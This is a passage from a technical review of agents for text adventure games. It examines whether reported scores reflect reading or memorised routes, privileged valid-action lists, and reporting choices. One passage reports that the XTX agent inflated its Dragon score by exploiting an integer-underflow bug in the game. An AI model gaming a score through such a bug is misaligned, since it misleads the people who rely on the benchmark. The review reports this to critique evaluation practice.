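$$\big[\,f_o(o),\; f_i(i),\; f_l(l),\; \hat f(N),\; \hat f(D)\,\big]$$

where the $f$'s are trained encoders and $\hat f$ is the fixed hash encoder from 2021. The agent can't look up the lantern in $\hat f(D)$. The code merely changes when the record changes, and the agent has to find out by playing what follows from each code.

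The mapping adds to Jericho's usual aids, since a human player would have to use up moves, and sometimes die, to find out what is next door. DRRN-LoG also has two features that the ordinary DRRN lacks: the inverse-dynamics task and an attention mechanism, which lets the network weigh the words of the description against the words of each command. Removing either one lowered the score on *Zork I*, so the codes can't account for all of the improvement over the DRRN.

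### Scores on six games

Gu and colleagues compared DRRN-LoG with two agents that process language in more elaborate ways. The first, from *Interactive Fiction Game Playing as Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension with Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2020), treats each turn as a question about a passage. The question is a verb phrase with a gap, such as "pick up ___", and the agent estimates the value of filling the gap with each object in the text. It also retrieves the two most recent observations that share an object with the current one. The second, KG-A2C, extracts a graph of objects and their relations from the text.

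These are the final scores, with the averages normalised. The last two columns are for agents without a text encoder.

| Game (points available) | DRRN | Hash agent (2021) | DRRN-LoG | Reading comprehension | LoG codes only | Perfect codes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I (350) | 39.4 | 35.5 | 51.2 | 38.3 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Zork III (7) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Pentari (70) | 26.5 | 51.9 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
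| Detective (360) | 290 | 290 | 288.8 | 317.7 | 281.3 | 280 |
| Ludicorp (150) | 12.7 | 14.8 | 16.7 | 10.9 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Inhumane (90) | 21.1 | 21.9 | 25.7 | 29.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Average | .28 | .34 | .36 | .41 | .21 | .22 |

KG-A2C averaged .27. More than four-fifths of the reading-comprehension agent's lead over DRRN-LoG comes from *Zork III*, where a single point is a seventh of the total score. Without that game, the reading-comprehension agent averages .41 and DRRN-LoG averages .40. *Pentari* again accounts for the hash agent's lead over the ordinary DRRN. Without *Pentari*, the hash agent and the ordinary DRRN both average .26, and DRRN-LoG averages .31.

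Gu and colleagues chose these six games because one or the other of the two rivals had done well on them, which they took as a sign that hidden information matters there. That choice makes DRRN-LoG's results against the rivals more impressive, but it also means the gain over the DRRN may be smaller on other games.

But the reasoning behind the choice is doubtful. Guo and colleagues also tested a version of their agent without the retrieved observations. It kept about four-fifths of the full agent's lead over the DRRN on these six games and still scored 2.83 on *Zork III*, so most of the advantage came from something other than memory. The scores are also unstable. The reading-comprehension agent scored 0 on *Inhumane* in 2020, and 29.8 when Gu and colleagues reran it after the game's version had changed.

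DRRN-LoG probably benefited mainly from telling apart rooms that look alike, and its own memory may matter less. When Gu and colleagues replaced its codes with the true number of the current room, the average stayed at .36. On *Zork I*, removing the information about the current room hurt performance much more than removing the stored descriptions.

### Codes without words

Jericho can also supply a number that identifies the game's exact internal state. With a code made from that number and the usual text encoders, the agent averaged .37, compared with .36 for DRRN-LoG, so DRRN-LoG's approximate codes were nearly as useful as perfect ones. When Gu and colleagues removed the text encoders, the average fell to .22 with the perfect codes and .21 with DRRN-LoG's.

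The averages understate the drop because scores on *Detective* barely changed. Over the other five games, DRRN-LoG's average fell from .27 to .10. *Zork III* is a partial exception, since the agent given only codes scored about twice as much there as the ordinary DRRN did with text.

Why did the hash agent of 2021 do so much better without words? It received three codes for each situation:

$$\big[\,\hat f(o),\; \hat f(i),\; \hat f(l)\,\big]$$

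Two situations with the same inventory therefore had a third of their input in common. Each code is a vector of $d$ random numbers with a squared length of about $d$, and unrelated codes are nearly at right angles. If two situations share one part out of three, the cosine of the angle between their full vectors is

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{d}{3d} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The cosine between the codes for two situations is about $\tfrac{1}{3}$ if they share one part and about $\tfrac{2}{3}$ if they share two. In a linear layer, an update that raises the value of one situation by 1 therefore raises the value of the other by about $\tfrac{1}{3}$ or $\tfrac{2}{3}$. This means the agent can use what it learns about carrying a lantern in one room when it is in the next. If each whole state has its own code, the cosine is about 0 and almost nothing carries over.

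The number of codes grows quickly too. An open window upstairs changes the code for the whole state even when the player is in the cellar. Ten such details, each with two conditions, give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ codes for what looks to the player like one situation, and the agent must learn each one separately. The 2021 hash agent avoided this problem because its codes covered only what the game displayed.

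Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared parts and don't discuss this effect of things out of sight. Testing an agent with a single code for the three displayed texts together would separate the two explanations, but they report no such test. DRRN-LoG is slightly puzzling under their explanation, because its code for the neighbours stays the same whenever the agent returns to a room. That overlap didn't help, as the last two columns of the table are almost identical.

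Gu and colleagues conclude that language matters when a game has very many possible observations and commands, because a text encoder gives similar situations similar values. The experiment supports the claim about similarity better than the claim about language, because removing the text encoders took away both the words and the overlap between situations. The 2021 hash agent had overlap but no words, and it averaged .34 on the same games. The experiment lacks a control agent with the three separate codes from 2021 plus the code for the whole state. If that agent also reached .36, the words would again have contributed nothing that codes could not.

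### Encoders that already know English

The text encoders in all these DRRN variants learn mainly from a single game. Researchers have also tried using a language model pretrained on ordinary English as the encoder, which has already learned, for example, that lanterns give light.

Singh, Singh and Modi (2021), in *Pre-trained Language Models as Prior Knowledge for Playing Text-based Games*, used DistilBERT, a small language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained it further on transcripts of people playing 590 games, none of them among the 14 test games. They then froze it, so that only the DRRN's own layers on top learned from the game's points. This agent scored 44.7 on *Zork I*. Without the training on transcripts, it scored 34.7, about the same as the hash agent. General English was evidently not enough, and the gain came from familiarity with how people play text games.

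The agent's behaviour changed in a sensible way. It usually climbed a tree for a jewelled egg before entering the house, which the plain DRRN didn't learn to do, and it turned on the lantern in the dark cellar, although that earns no reward by itself. The lantern is weaker evidence of a change than the egg, because the DRRN also turned it on in the transcript by Hausknecht and colleagues.

Singh and colleagues then put agents trained on *Zork I* into *Zork III* without further training. Over 300 episodes, their agent averaged 0.06 points per episode and the plain DRRN 0.007, or about 18 points in total against two. They ran each agent only twice per game, though for half the usual number of steps. Their agent averaged 15.7% over the 14 games, above the reading-comprehension agent's 14.2%, but the lower figure includes that agent's old score of 0 on *Inhumane*. With the three scores that Gu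 and colleagues got by rerunning the reading-comprehension agent, its average would be 15.5%.

Freezing the encoder may be important. In *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) compared frozen language models with ones fine-tuned on the game's rewards. The fine-tuned models scored lower during training, both on *Zork I* and on TextWorld Commonsense, a set of generated games about tidying a house. Training one of the models, RoBERTa, on *Zork I* moved its representation of "bloody axe" closer to "kitchen", because both occur early in the game on a rewarded path. It also moved "egg" and "nest" away from "chicken", a word the game never uses. Gruppi and colleagues call this semantic degeneration and blame it for the low scores.

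Loss of meaning can't be the whole explanation, because their hash agent learned to play with encodings that carried no meaning. They also mention that the encodings keep changing during training, which is the drawback that Yao and colleagues suspected in the ordinary DRRN. These changes would explain the low training scores without any reference to meaning.

Meaning is more relevant to the results on reworded text. Gruppi and colleagues paraphrased the texts with a language model, or replaced words with synonyms and more general terms. The agent with frozen RoBERTa scored about as well as before. On *Zork I*, the agent with adjusted RoBERTa did worse, and the hash agent could not score at all. This is the rewording half of the test for meaning that the 2021 experiment lacked. The other half makes small edits that change the right command, and a frozen encoder could still fail it because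 it gives similar sentences similar vectors.

They also tested agents on household games with words that had not occurred in training. These are the normalised scores:

| Encoder | Medium, familiar words | Medium, new words | Hard, familiar words | Hard, new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash codes | .58 | .15 | .22 | .09 |
| GloVe word vectors | .58 | .43 | .35 | .26 |
| ALBERT, frozen | .66 | .65 | .41 | .16 |
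| RoBERTa, frozen | .70 | .53 | .40 | .19 |

On the medium games with familiar words, the codes were not far behind the language models. The gap was large with new words, as one would expect if codes are useless for unfamiliar text. But on the hard games, knowing the new words was not enough. The frozen models also lost more than half their score, and GloVe, a much simpler set of pretrained word vectors, did better than either.

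In *An Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Text-based Games*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2022) found a sharper trade-off in other generated games. Word vectors learned from scratch did better than any pretrained ones on the 100 training games but poorly on 20 unseen games. Vectors from BERT and FastText did better on the unseen games with three of the four encoder types. An evaluation on the training games alone would therefore have favoured the vectors that generalised badly. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which adjusting all of BERT took longer than freezing it but gave better results, so the damage that Gruppi and colleagues found is not inevitable.

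LoRA is a compromise that leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) tested it on estimating how much influence an agent has over what happens next in a grid world described in text. The typical error was 0.056 bits with LoRA and 0.107 with a frozen encoder, and LoRA avoided the instability of adjusting every weight. However, the encoder in that test did not have to learn from a game's score, which is a much sparser signal.

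## Agents that memorise a route through one game

The hash agent doesn't use the meaning of the words, but it still needs the screen to tell one situation from another. In a deterministic game, an agent can do without the screen, because the same list of commands always has the same result. In *Zork I*, the eleven commands from "open mailbox" to "down" earn 35 points even if the agent ignores the game's replies. Engineers call this open-loop control, as opposed to closed-loop control, in which each action depends on the latest observation.

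### The Brute

Researchers ran into this problem earlier with the Arcade Learning Environment, which connects learning agents to dozens of Atari 2600 video games. The console had no source of random numbers, and the environment starts every game in the same state. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe an algorithm called the Brute, which some of them designed to exploit this. It works as follows:

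1. The Brute builds a tree in which each node $h$ is a complete history, meaning every action and screen since the start of the game.
2. When it tries an action $a$ at a node, it records the reward $r$ and the next node $h'$. One trial is enough, because the same action will always lead to the same place.
3. After each episode it works backwards from the last node to the first, updating the value of each action it took:

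$$\hat q(h,a) = r(h,a) + \max_b \hat q(h',b)$$

4. In the next episode it follows the highest values, with an occasional random action. These random actions become rarer at nodes it has visited often, so most of the searching happens towards the end of the best route so far.

Untried actions have a value of $-\infty$, so $\hat q(h,a)$ is the best total the Brute has obtained from that point on. The histories include the screens, but the screens add no information in a deterministic game because the earlier actions determine what they show.

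To defeat such methods, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At every time step there is a probability $\varsigma$ that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If the agent chooses $a$, the game executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25 and compared the Brute with DQN, the standard deep Q-learning agent for Atari. These are average scores over the last hundred episodes of training:

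| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN on two of the five games when they were deterministic. (In 2015, under a different protocol, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.) With sticky actions, it lost at least 62% of its score on every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%. The Brute fails because its histories stop repeating. After twenty changes of action, the chance that the game has delayed none of them is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, so the Brute keeps reaching nodes it has never visited.

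Randomising only the start of the game is a much weaker remedy. Some researchers had begun each test with a random number of idle moves, or at a random point in a human player's game. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under both schemes. Everything after the start remains deterministic, so the Brute only has to add a separate branch to its tree for each starting point. Sticky actions later became the default in *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research. They usually lower the scores of the two agents tested there, but the better agent stays ahead.

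### How long a route survives

In a text game, chance events such as the thief in *Zork I* can do the work of sticky actions. Suppose that each step has a 2% chance of departing from the script, and that any departure ruins the rest of the route. A route of 100 steps then survives with probability

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

An average score can hide how fragile a memorised route is, because the agent will probably still earn the points near the start. In the *Zork I* transcript, the agent earns 10 points with its sixth command and 25 with its eleventh. An agent replaying the same commands would earn those points with probabilities of $0.98^6 \approx 0.89$ and $0.98^{11} \approx 0.80$, so it would still average about 29 of the 35 points. An agent that never gets much beyond the cellar could therefore be following a fixed list and lose few points when the seed varies.

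A table that assigns a command to each situation is much more robust than a list of commands. If the thief takes the sword, the next command on the list may make no sense, but the table can have an entry for being in that room without a sword. Suppose the agent has such an entry for nine out of ten departures from the route. The chance of failure at each step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises to $0.998^{100}$, or about 82%. The table could identify situations by random codes instead of their text, and the hash agent did perform about as well as the ordinary DRRN when the seed varied. So varying the seed can expose a memorised list, but it can't show that an agent understands the text.

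Open-loop replay is a more direct test for a memorised list of commands. The researcher records the commands from the agent's best episode, enters them again under many new seeds without looking at the game's replies, and compares the average score with the agent's own. If the two are about equal, a player can score that well without reading the screen, so the agent's score is no evidence that the agent reads it. If the replay scores much lower, the agent must be responding to something on the screen, although it may be using the text only as a label for the current state. The agent must not have trained on the new seeds, since it could have learned a separate route for each of a few seeds. With a single fixed seed, replay reproduces the original score exactly, whatever kind of agent produced it.

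### Go-Explore in text games

The Brute starts every episode from the beginning and does not recognise when two histories lead to the same state. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a more efficient search, which stores promising states, returns to them and explores from there. This search takes advantage of determinism. Once it has found a good route, a second phase trains a policy that can cope with randomness.

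*Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (Madotto, Namazifar et al., 2020) adapted this method to generated text games. Its program adds up pretrained word vectors for the words in the room description, attaches the points earned so far, and rounds the result, so that similar situations fall into the same "cell". For each cell, it keeps the route with the most points, breaking ties by fewest steps. To explore, it picks a cell, returns to it, and types random commands from the list of valid actions. In the second phase, a network learns to produce the recorded commands word by word from the text on the screen.

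The first test of the search used ten games in which the only reward is for picking up a coin at least 30 commands from the start. The search found the coin after about 205,000 steps on average and always by the shortest route. Two Q-learning agents with a bonus for reaching new states needed more than 500,000 steps, and their routes took about 39 and 42 commands.

The second set consisted of 4,440 cooking games, in which the player gathers ingredients and follows a recipe. Madotto and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, then one network for all the games, and finally one network that they tested on 444 games it had not seen. The table gives the share of the available points:

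| Method | One network per game | One network for all games | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes found by the search | 98% | – | – |
| Network trained on those routes | 88% | 56% | 51% |
| DRRN | 81% | 23% | 22% |

The search won 96% of the games by choosing random valid commands and keeping good records. Because the games are deterministic, replaying its routes without looking at the screen would have achieved the full 98%. The network that looked at the screen got only 88%, even though it had to learn just one route in each game. Madotto and colleagues mention that different moments in these games can have very similar descriptions but need different commands. A fixed list of commands avoids this problem because it doesn't use the descriptions.

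Both networks perform much worse when they have to play many games, but only a little worse again on unseen ones. Most of the DRRN's 81% evidently depended on having a separate network for each game. The network trained on the routes learned something that transfers, since it won 207 of the 444 unseen games while the DRRN won 37. It also had the harder task, because it had to write its own commands while the DRRN chose from the valid-action list. But the unseen games share their verbs and types of recipe with the training games, so the result shows transfer to new kitchens more than to new kinds of game.

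*How To Avoid Being Eaten By a Grue* applied a version of Go-Explore to *Zork I*. A later agent, XTX, from *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games*, also returns to a promising position before exploring, but without restoring saved positions. At the start of each episode, a small language model imitates a sample of the agent's best past episodes, chosen with a preference for short ones. The model's input is the current text and the last two commands. Once the agent has matched the highest score in that sample, or taken as many steps as the longest episode in it, the inverse-dynamics agent of Yao and colleagues takes over to explore.

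When the games were deterministic, XTX averaged 103.4 points on *Zork I* and the DRRN averaged 40.3. Over twelve games, their average normalised scores were 56.3% and 29.5%. Part of XTX's lead comes from a bug in *Dragon*, where 25 points are available. XTX averaged 96.7 by exploiting an integer underflow, in which a number falls below the smallest value the program can store and wraps round to a huge one. XTX's published average can be reproduced only by counting *Dragon* as 100%. Without that game, XTX averages about 52% and the DRRN 33%.

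Five of the games also have results for versions with chance events and irrelevant sentences added to the text. On these five, XTX's average fell from about 40% to 32%, and the DRRN's from 22% to 19%. On *Zork I*, XTX dropped from 103.4 to 67.7, while the DRRN went from 40.3 to 41.3. The survival calculation predicts roughly this pattern, since XTX's points lie further along the route. XTX's best episodes on *Zork I* still averaged 143 points, compared with 152.7 before, so it could still get deep into the game, but less reliably. A fixed list of commands would probably have done much worse. Both agents had trained with the randomness, so the results do not show how an agent trained on the deterministic version would cope if randomness were suddenly added.

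### Language models that replay the same game

Agents built on language models can also learn a route by writing notes after one episode and using them in the next. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets up a benchmark for this, in which an agent plays one Jericho game fifty times, with up to 110 steps per episode. Every episode starts from the same state. The agent's result is its average score over all fifty episodes, as a share of the game's maximum score.

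The paper's own agent, EvoTest, uses two language models. One plays the game, and the other reads the transcript afterwards and rewrites the player's prompt. The second model is instructed to include a "Walkthrough" section and a list of actions to avoid. It also adjusts settings such as how random the player's choices are, and fills a memory with commands that earned points. Each entry's key is a hash of the text on the screen. In *Detective*, for example, the hash of the closet's description maps to "get pistol", and when that description reappears, the player gets a hint that the command worked before. This memory is much like the hash agent, with a lookup table in place of the network.

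With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the player, EvoTest averaged 0.47 over six games, compared with 0.11 for the same model with a fixed prompt. It scored 0.94 on *Detective* but only 0.14 (about 49 points) on *Zork I*. With GPT-5.1, these scores rose to 0.98 and 0.24. By the last episode, the prompt for *Detective* began "Follow this exact sequence to score 330 / 360 and win". This written walkthrough mattered most, as the score fell to 0.52 without prompt rewriting but only to 0.82 without the memory.

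The model that writes the notes does use meaning. It can use the message "You can't go that way" to identify a failed move, whereas a Q-learning agent only receives a reward of zero, as it does for many useful commands. One of the paper's examples is less convincing. The prompt printed in the paper lists asking a technician in *Library* about some gates as worth 2 points, but He et al. say that EvoTest discovered the command's value even though it brings no immediate points.

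Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, keep the notes in numerical form. Their agent, JitRL, stores a summary of each situation, the command it chose, and a discounted sum of the rewards that followed. Another language model assigns these rewards after the episode by judging how useful each step was. When JitRL meets a similar situation, it looks up the ten closest matches and computes

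$$\hat A(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \hat V(s)$$

where $\hat V(s)$ is the average return over all the matches and $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the average over those in which the agent chose command $a$. It then adjusts the language model's preference $z(s,a)$ for that command:

$$z'(s,a) = z(s,a) + \beta \hat A(s,a)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much past results count. (In practice, JitRL first rescales $\hat A$ and sometimes gives untried commands a bonus.) In the Loud Room of *Zork I*, for example, the model initially scores "take platinum bar" at 0.92 and "echo" at 0.30. Taking the bar fails because of the noise, while "echo" quiets the room. The adjustment changes the scores to 0.42 and 1.50. If these were the only two options, the probability of "echo" would rise from 35% to 75%.

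Li and colleagues compared the methods over fifty episodes of up to 60 steps. JitRL chooses from the valid-action list. Each cell gives the average score and then the score in the last episode:

| Game (points available) | Fixed prompt | EvoTest | JitRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library (30) | 10.0 / 10 | 21.5 / 26 | 25.9 / 30 |
| Zork I (350) | 8.5 / 10 | 46.8 / 54 | 53.0 / 69 |
| Zork III (7) | 0.2 / 0 | 2.6 / 4 | 3.1 / 5 |

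Very little of this is likely to help in another game. "Echo" is the answer to one puzzle, and the directions to the closet in *Detective* do not apply to *Zork I*. He et al. acknowledge that EvoTest overfits to the game it is playing, and that its strategies might fail if a key were in a different room. The evolved prompts also contain general advice, such as examining every object in a new room, which could help in other games. A simple test would be to give a player only that advice and start it on a new game.

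Li and colleagues did test transfer, but on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. When JitRL could use only memories from other tasks, it succeeded on 55% of tasks on the forum site, compared with 36% for the fixed agent. On the code management site, the rates were 39% and 37%. Because the websites were familiar, even the forum result mainly shows transfer to new tasks on a known site, rather than to a new site.

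### Is finding the route the real achievement?

One defence of these methods is that the agents had to find their routes themselves, which is hard. In the coin games, a player choosing randomly among the five available commands would have one chance in $5^{30}$, or about $10^{21}$, of walking straight to the coin. Q-learning agents without an exploration bonus never found it in games this hard. In *Zork I*, *How To Avoid Being Eaten By a Grue* identifies the dark cellar, at around 40 points, as a bottleneck. Getting past such places quickly is also valuable. With the same language model, Qwen3-32B, JitRL averaged 42.1 points on *Zork I* after fifty episodes, while the best of seven settings for conventional reinforcement learning averaged 40.7 and used 3,200 episodes.

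This is a good defence of the scores as measurements of search. It also suits EvoTest's benchmark, which is explicitly meant to measure how fast an agent improves at one game. But successful search is poor evidence of reading. Madotto and colleagues' program won nearly all of the cooking games with random valid commands, using the text only to group similar situations. Excluding *Dragon*, XTX still averaged about 45% when it explored at random after returning to a promising state, compared with 33% for the DRRN and 52% for the full agent. Smarter exploration mattered more in *Zork I*, where the random version scored only 34.1.

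The defence also depends on the environment the agent will have to work in. *Go-Explore* distinguishes tasks that are random only at test time from tasks that are also random during training. In the first case, developers can reasonably search in a deterministic simulator and then train a more robust policy, but the score that counts is that policy's score with the randomness switched on. In the second case, the agent cannot rely on replaying its commands to return to a promising state, so the original method does not apply without changes.

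## Scores raised by telling the agent which actions are valid

Madotto and colleagues' search program could win nearly all of its cooking games with random commands because every command came from the valid-action list. The DRRN also chooses from such a list in most of the experiments described so far. The list lets the agent choose a command instead of writing one, and it reveals facts about the game that the text has not yet given.

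### From composing to choosing

Hausknecht and colleagues count about 240 billion possible four-word commands in a game with a 700-word vocabulary, of which perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment.

The *Zork I* transcript shows how much this helps. At the first six steps, the list held 4, 5, 6, 4, 5 and 6 commands. An agent that picked at random would therefore take exactly this route into the kitchen, and earn 10 points, about once in

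$$4 \times 5 \times 6 \times 4 \times 5 \times 6 = 14{,}400$$

episodes. The DRRN trained for 1.6 million steps, or at least 16,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, and other routes also lead to the kitchen. Luck alone would find those points. For an agent that filled templates at random, with about 115 million possible commands at each step, the odds would be about one in $10^{48}$. Synonyms would improve them, but nowhere near enough.

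A short list also makes the agent's value estimates more accurate. The Q-learning update uses the highest estimated value among the next commands, and every estimate contains some error. Suppose the commands are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of 10 estimates will then be about $1.5\sigma$ too high on average, and the highest of 700 about $3.1\sigma$ too high. The update carries this excess into the estimates for earlier commands. Hausknecht and colleagues saw more overestimation in an agent that had to consider the whole vocabulary than in the DRRN.

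### What the list gives away

Jericho builds the list of valid actions by filling templates with objects, which it can take from the noun phrases in the text or from the game's internal object record. With the internal record, an object can appear on the list before it is mentioned in the text. Microsoft Research gives the example of "take off watch", which reveals that the player is wearing a watch, much as "unlock box" reveals a locked box.

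Missing commands are informative too. At the start of *Zork I*, the list includes "north", "south" and "west" but not "east", the direction of the boarded door. A human player has to try the door or infer from the word "boarded" that it won't open. Jericho has already tried it, so an agent given the list can effectively see one step ahead.

The DRRN scores each command separately and never takes the whole list as input. Its Q-values depend only on the observation, but the set of commands it can choose from depends on the true state of the game, so that set can reveal hidden information. In the living room in *Zork I*, for example, "open trap" can be on the list only after the rug has moved. An agent that always ranks "open trap" above "move rug" will choose correctly both before and after the rug moves, even if it sees only the words "Living Room". This probably explains how the location-only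 agent of 2021 could score at all in places where the order of commands matters.

Jericho's list of valid commands also has faults. It occasionally misses a valid command, because Jericho looks for changes in the record of objects and some changes affect only other variables. It also includes commands that change something but are pointless. Building the list takes a lot of computation, since with 237 templates and ten objects at hand, Jericho could have to try up to $237 \times 10^2 = 23{,}700$ commands at every step, although templates with fewer than two blanks need fewer trials.

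### Agents that write their own commands

Template agents choose a template and then the words to fill it. Hausknecht and colleagues built one called TDQN, which estimates separate values for templates and words. *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) introduced another, KG-A2C, which chooses words to suit the template, mostly from its graph of objects.

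Both agents still rely on the valid-action list during training. An extra term in the loss rewards them for giving high probability to templates and words that appear in valid commands. When Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht removed this help from KG-A2C, it failed to score any points on *Zork I* in the same number of steps. With the help, it reached about 34. Removing the graph instead made learning slightly slower but left the score at about 34. In this game, then, the list was essential and the graph, which gives the agent its name, was not. (The graph did more elsewhere. Across 28 games, using it to restrict the choice of words raised the score in ten and lowered it in six.)

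A version that wrote commands word by word reached only 8 points, although during training it executed a random valid command half the time.

*A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (Ryu, Fang and colleagues, 2023) used valid commands only in training, to guide exploration. Its agent writes commands from the game's text without a language model or a knowledge graph, and on average over ten Jericho games it beat agents that use them. This is evidence that elaborate language processing isn't necessary, but the agent still had access to the list of valid commands during training.

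Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, removed the list altogether. Their system, CALM, is a version of the small language model GPT-2 that they trained further on 426 transcripts of people playing text games, none of them among the 28 test games. It works in three stages:

1. CALM reads the last two observations and the command between them, and proposes the 30 commands that it considers most likely.
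2. A small classifier, which judges from the game's replies whether a command worked, filters out proposals that have turned out to be invalid.
3. A DRRN learns from the game's points which of the remaining commands to choose.

The table compares these agents with the ordinary DRRN and with NAIL, which plays by hand-written rules. The averages are normalised scores over the same 28 games.

| Agent | Source of commands | Use of the valid-action list | Average | Zork I |
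|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIL | Hand-written rules | None | 5.6% | 10.3 |
| TDQN | Templates | Training | 6.9% | 9.9 |
| CALM with DRRN | Language model | None | 9.4% | 30.4 |
| KG-A2C | Templates | Training | 10.8% | 34.0 |
| DRRN | Valid-action list | Training and play | 11.4% | 32.6 |

The averages for TDQN and the DRRN come from the scores Hausknecht and colleagues published in 2019. Yao and colleagues report an average of 13.0% for the DRRN, but in four games their DRRN column contains TDQN's 2019 score. In *Omniquest*, for example, it lists 16.8, although the DRRN had scored 5. In every game, the column matches the better of the two agents, which made CALM look worse than it should have.

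CALM scored fairly close to the agents that use the list, even though its 30 proposals included only about 40% of the valid commands. Yao and colleagues suggest that it leaves out useless commands that people never type, such as "throw egg at sword". CALM learned mainly from the transcripts. Without them, GPT-2 produced commands that the games could not parse. With the transcripts but without GPT-2's earlier training on ordinary text, the average score was 6.8%. Choosing at random among CALM's proposals gave 1.8%, so the proposals alone were not enough.

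CALM also beat both the DRRN and KG-A2C in eight games, of which Yao and colleagues single out *Detective*, *Inhumane* and *Snacktime*. The wins on *Detective* and *Inhumane* look doubtful. CALM scored 289.7 and 25.7 on them, compared with 197.8 and at most 0.7 for the 2019 DRRN. But the DRRN that Yao and colleagues trained in 2021, with the list of valid actions, scored 290 and 21.1. CALM's DRRN trained for a million steps and kept a separate memory of its best episodes, so the training method could account for most of its lead over the 2019 scores.

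CALM needs the words themselves to propose commands, so it could not work from random codes. The DRRN that chooses among the proposals, however, could still treat the text as arbitrary labels. Replacing the text with codes for the DRRN alone would test this, but the 2020 experiments do not include that control.

### Valid commands in a language model's prompt

Researchers who test language models often put similar help into the prompt. In the December 2026 version of TALES, Cui and colleagues distinguish privileged information, which the player could never obtain inside the game, from domain information, which the player could discover by playing. The valid-action list is privileged information, while the command templates that many games display in response to "help" are domain information.

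They measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, without any training on the games. The test used ten cooking games from TextWorld, one for each level of difficulty. Each row below uses the kind of help that an existing benchmark or training framework gives:

| Prompt modelled on | Help included | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TALES | None | 18% |
| BALROG | Command templates and rules of the game | 28% |
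| IGE | Command templates and rules of the game | 28% |
| AgentBoard | Command templates | 32% |
| verl-agent | Valid-action list | 39% |

The valid-action list more than doubled the score, and the templates alone nearly doubled it. Adding rules such as "You can only cook meals in the kitchen" brought no further gain, although a difference of four percentage points across ten games may be due to chance. The strongest models already score 100% on these games without help, so the effect matters mainly for weaker models.

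In an appendix, Cui and colleagues trained the same model by reinforcement learning, using three kinds of prompt: one without help, one with the text of the "help" command and one with the valid-action list. They trained on other versions of the games than the ones used for testing, and averaged the results over three random seeds. There were four families of games:

- In TextWorldExpress, a set of short games about tasks such as sorting and map reading, the list brought a very large gain. The "help" text brought none, because it only repeats the task.
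- In ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks, the list also brought a very large gain. ALFWorld answers every failed command with "Nothing happens", so a player without the list gets no hint about what went wrong.
- In the TextWorld cooking games, the list brought no similar gain.
- In ScienceWorld, which has tasks such as melting lead, the list lowered the score.

Cui and colleagues offer two reasons for the last two results. Some valid commands look harmless on a list but make the task impossible to finish. In a cooking game, for example, the agent could eat an ingredient that the recipe needs. In ScienceWorld, the list can also get long enough to fill the prompt with useless commands. Training there took about 54 hours with the list and 22 without it.

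The "help" text improved results in the three families where it contains useful information. Cui and colleagues conclude that domain information generalises better than privileged information, and that developers should avoid training with the valid-action list because models come to rely on it too much. The different results across games fit that conclusion but do not establish it. The appendix reports no direct test in which a model trained with the list then plays without it.

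They also write that, outside ALFWorld, models given the list of valid actions learned little or nothing during training. The large gain in TextWorldExpress must then have come mostly from having the list in the prompt.

Elsewhere in the paper, Cui and colleagues summarise these results by saying that privileged information can inflate the success rate "by up to 60%". They don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, and they plot the scores without listing them. A success rate of 20% would rise to 80% if they mean percentage points, but only to 32% if they mean a relative increase. Percentage points seem more likely. In the test without training, the list had already raised the score by 117% in relative terms, and a relative gain of 60% would hardly be the "extremely large differential" that they describe in the appendix.

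### Reporting choices that have the same effect

A score can also rise because of how researchers report it.

One choice is to report the maximum score instead of the final score. CALM's average rises from 9.4% to 14.7% if each game counts by the best score the agent saw. The maximum also grows with the amount of play. If an agent has a lucky episode once in a thousand, the probability of at least one in $N$ episodes is

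$$1 - 0.999^N$$

which is 63% for 1,000 episodes and over 99.99% for 10,000. The agent need not have improved at all. Maximum scores can also hide a failure that final scores reveal, as with the location-only agent of 2021, whose best episodes were almost as good as the ordinary DRRN's.

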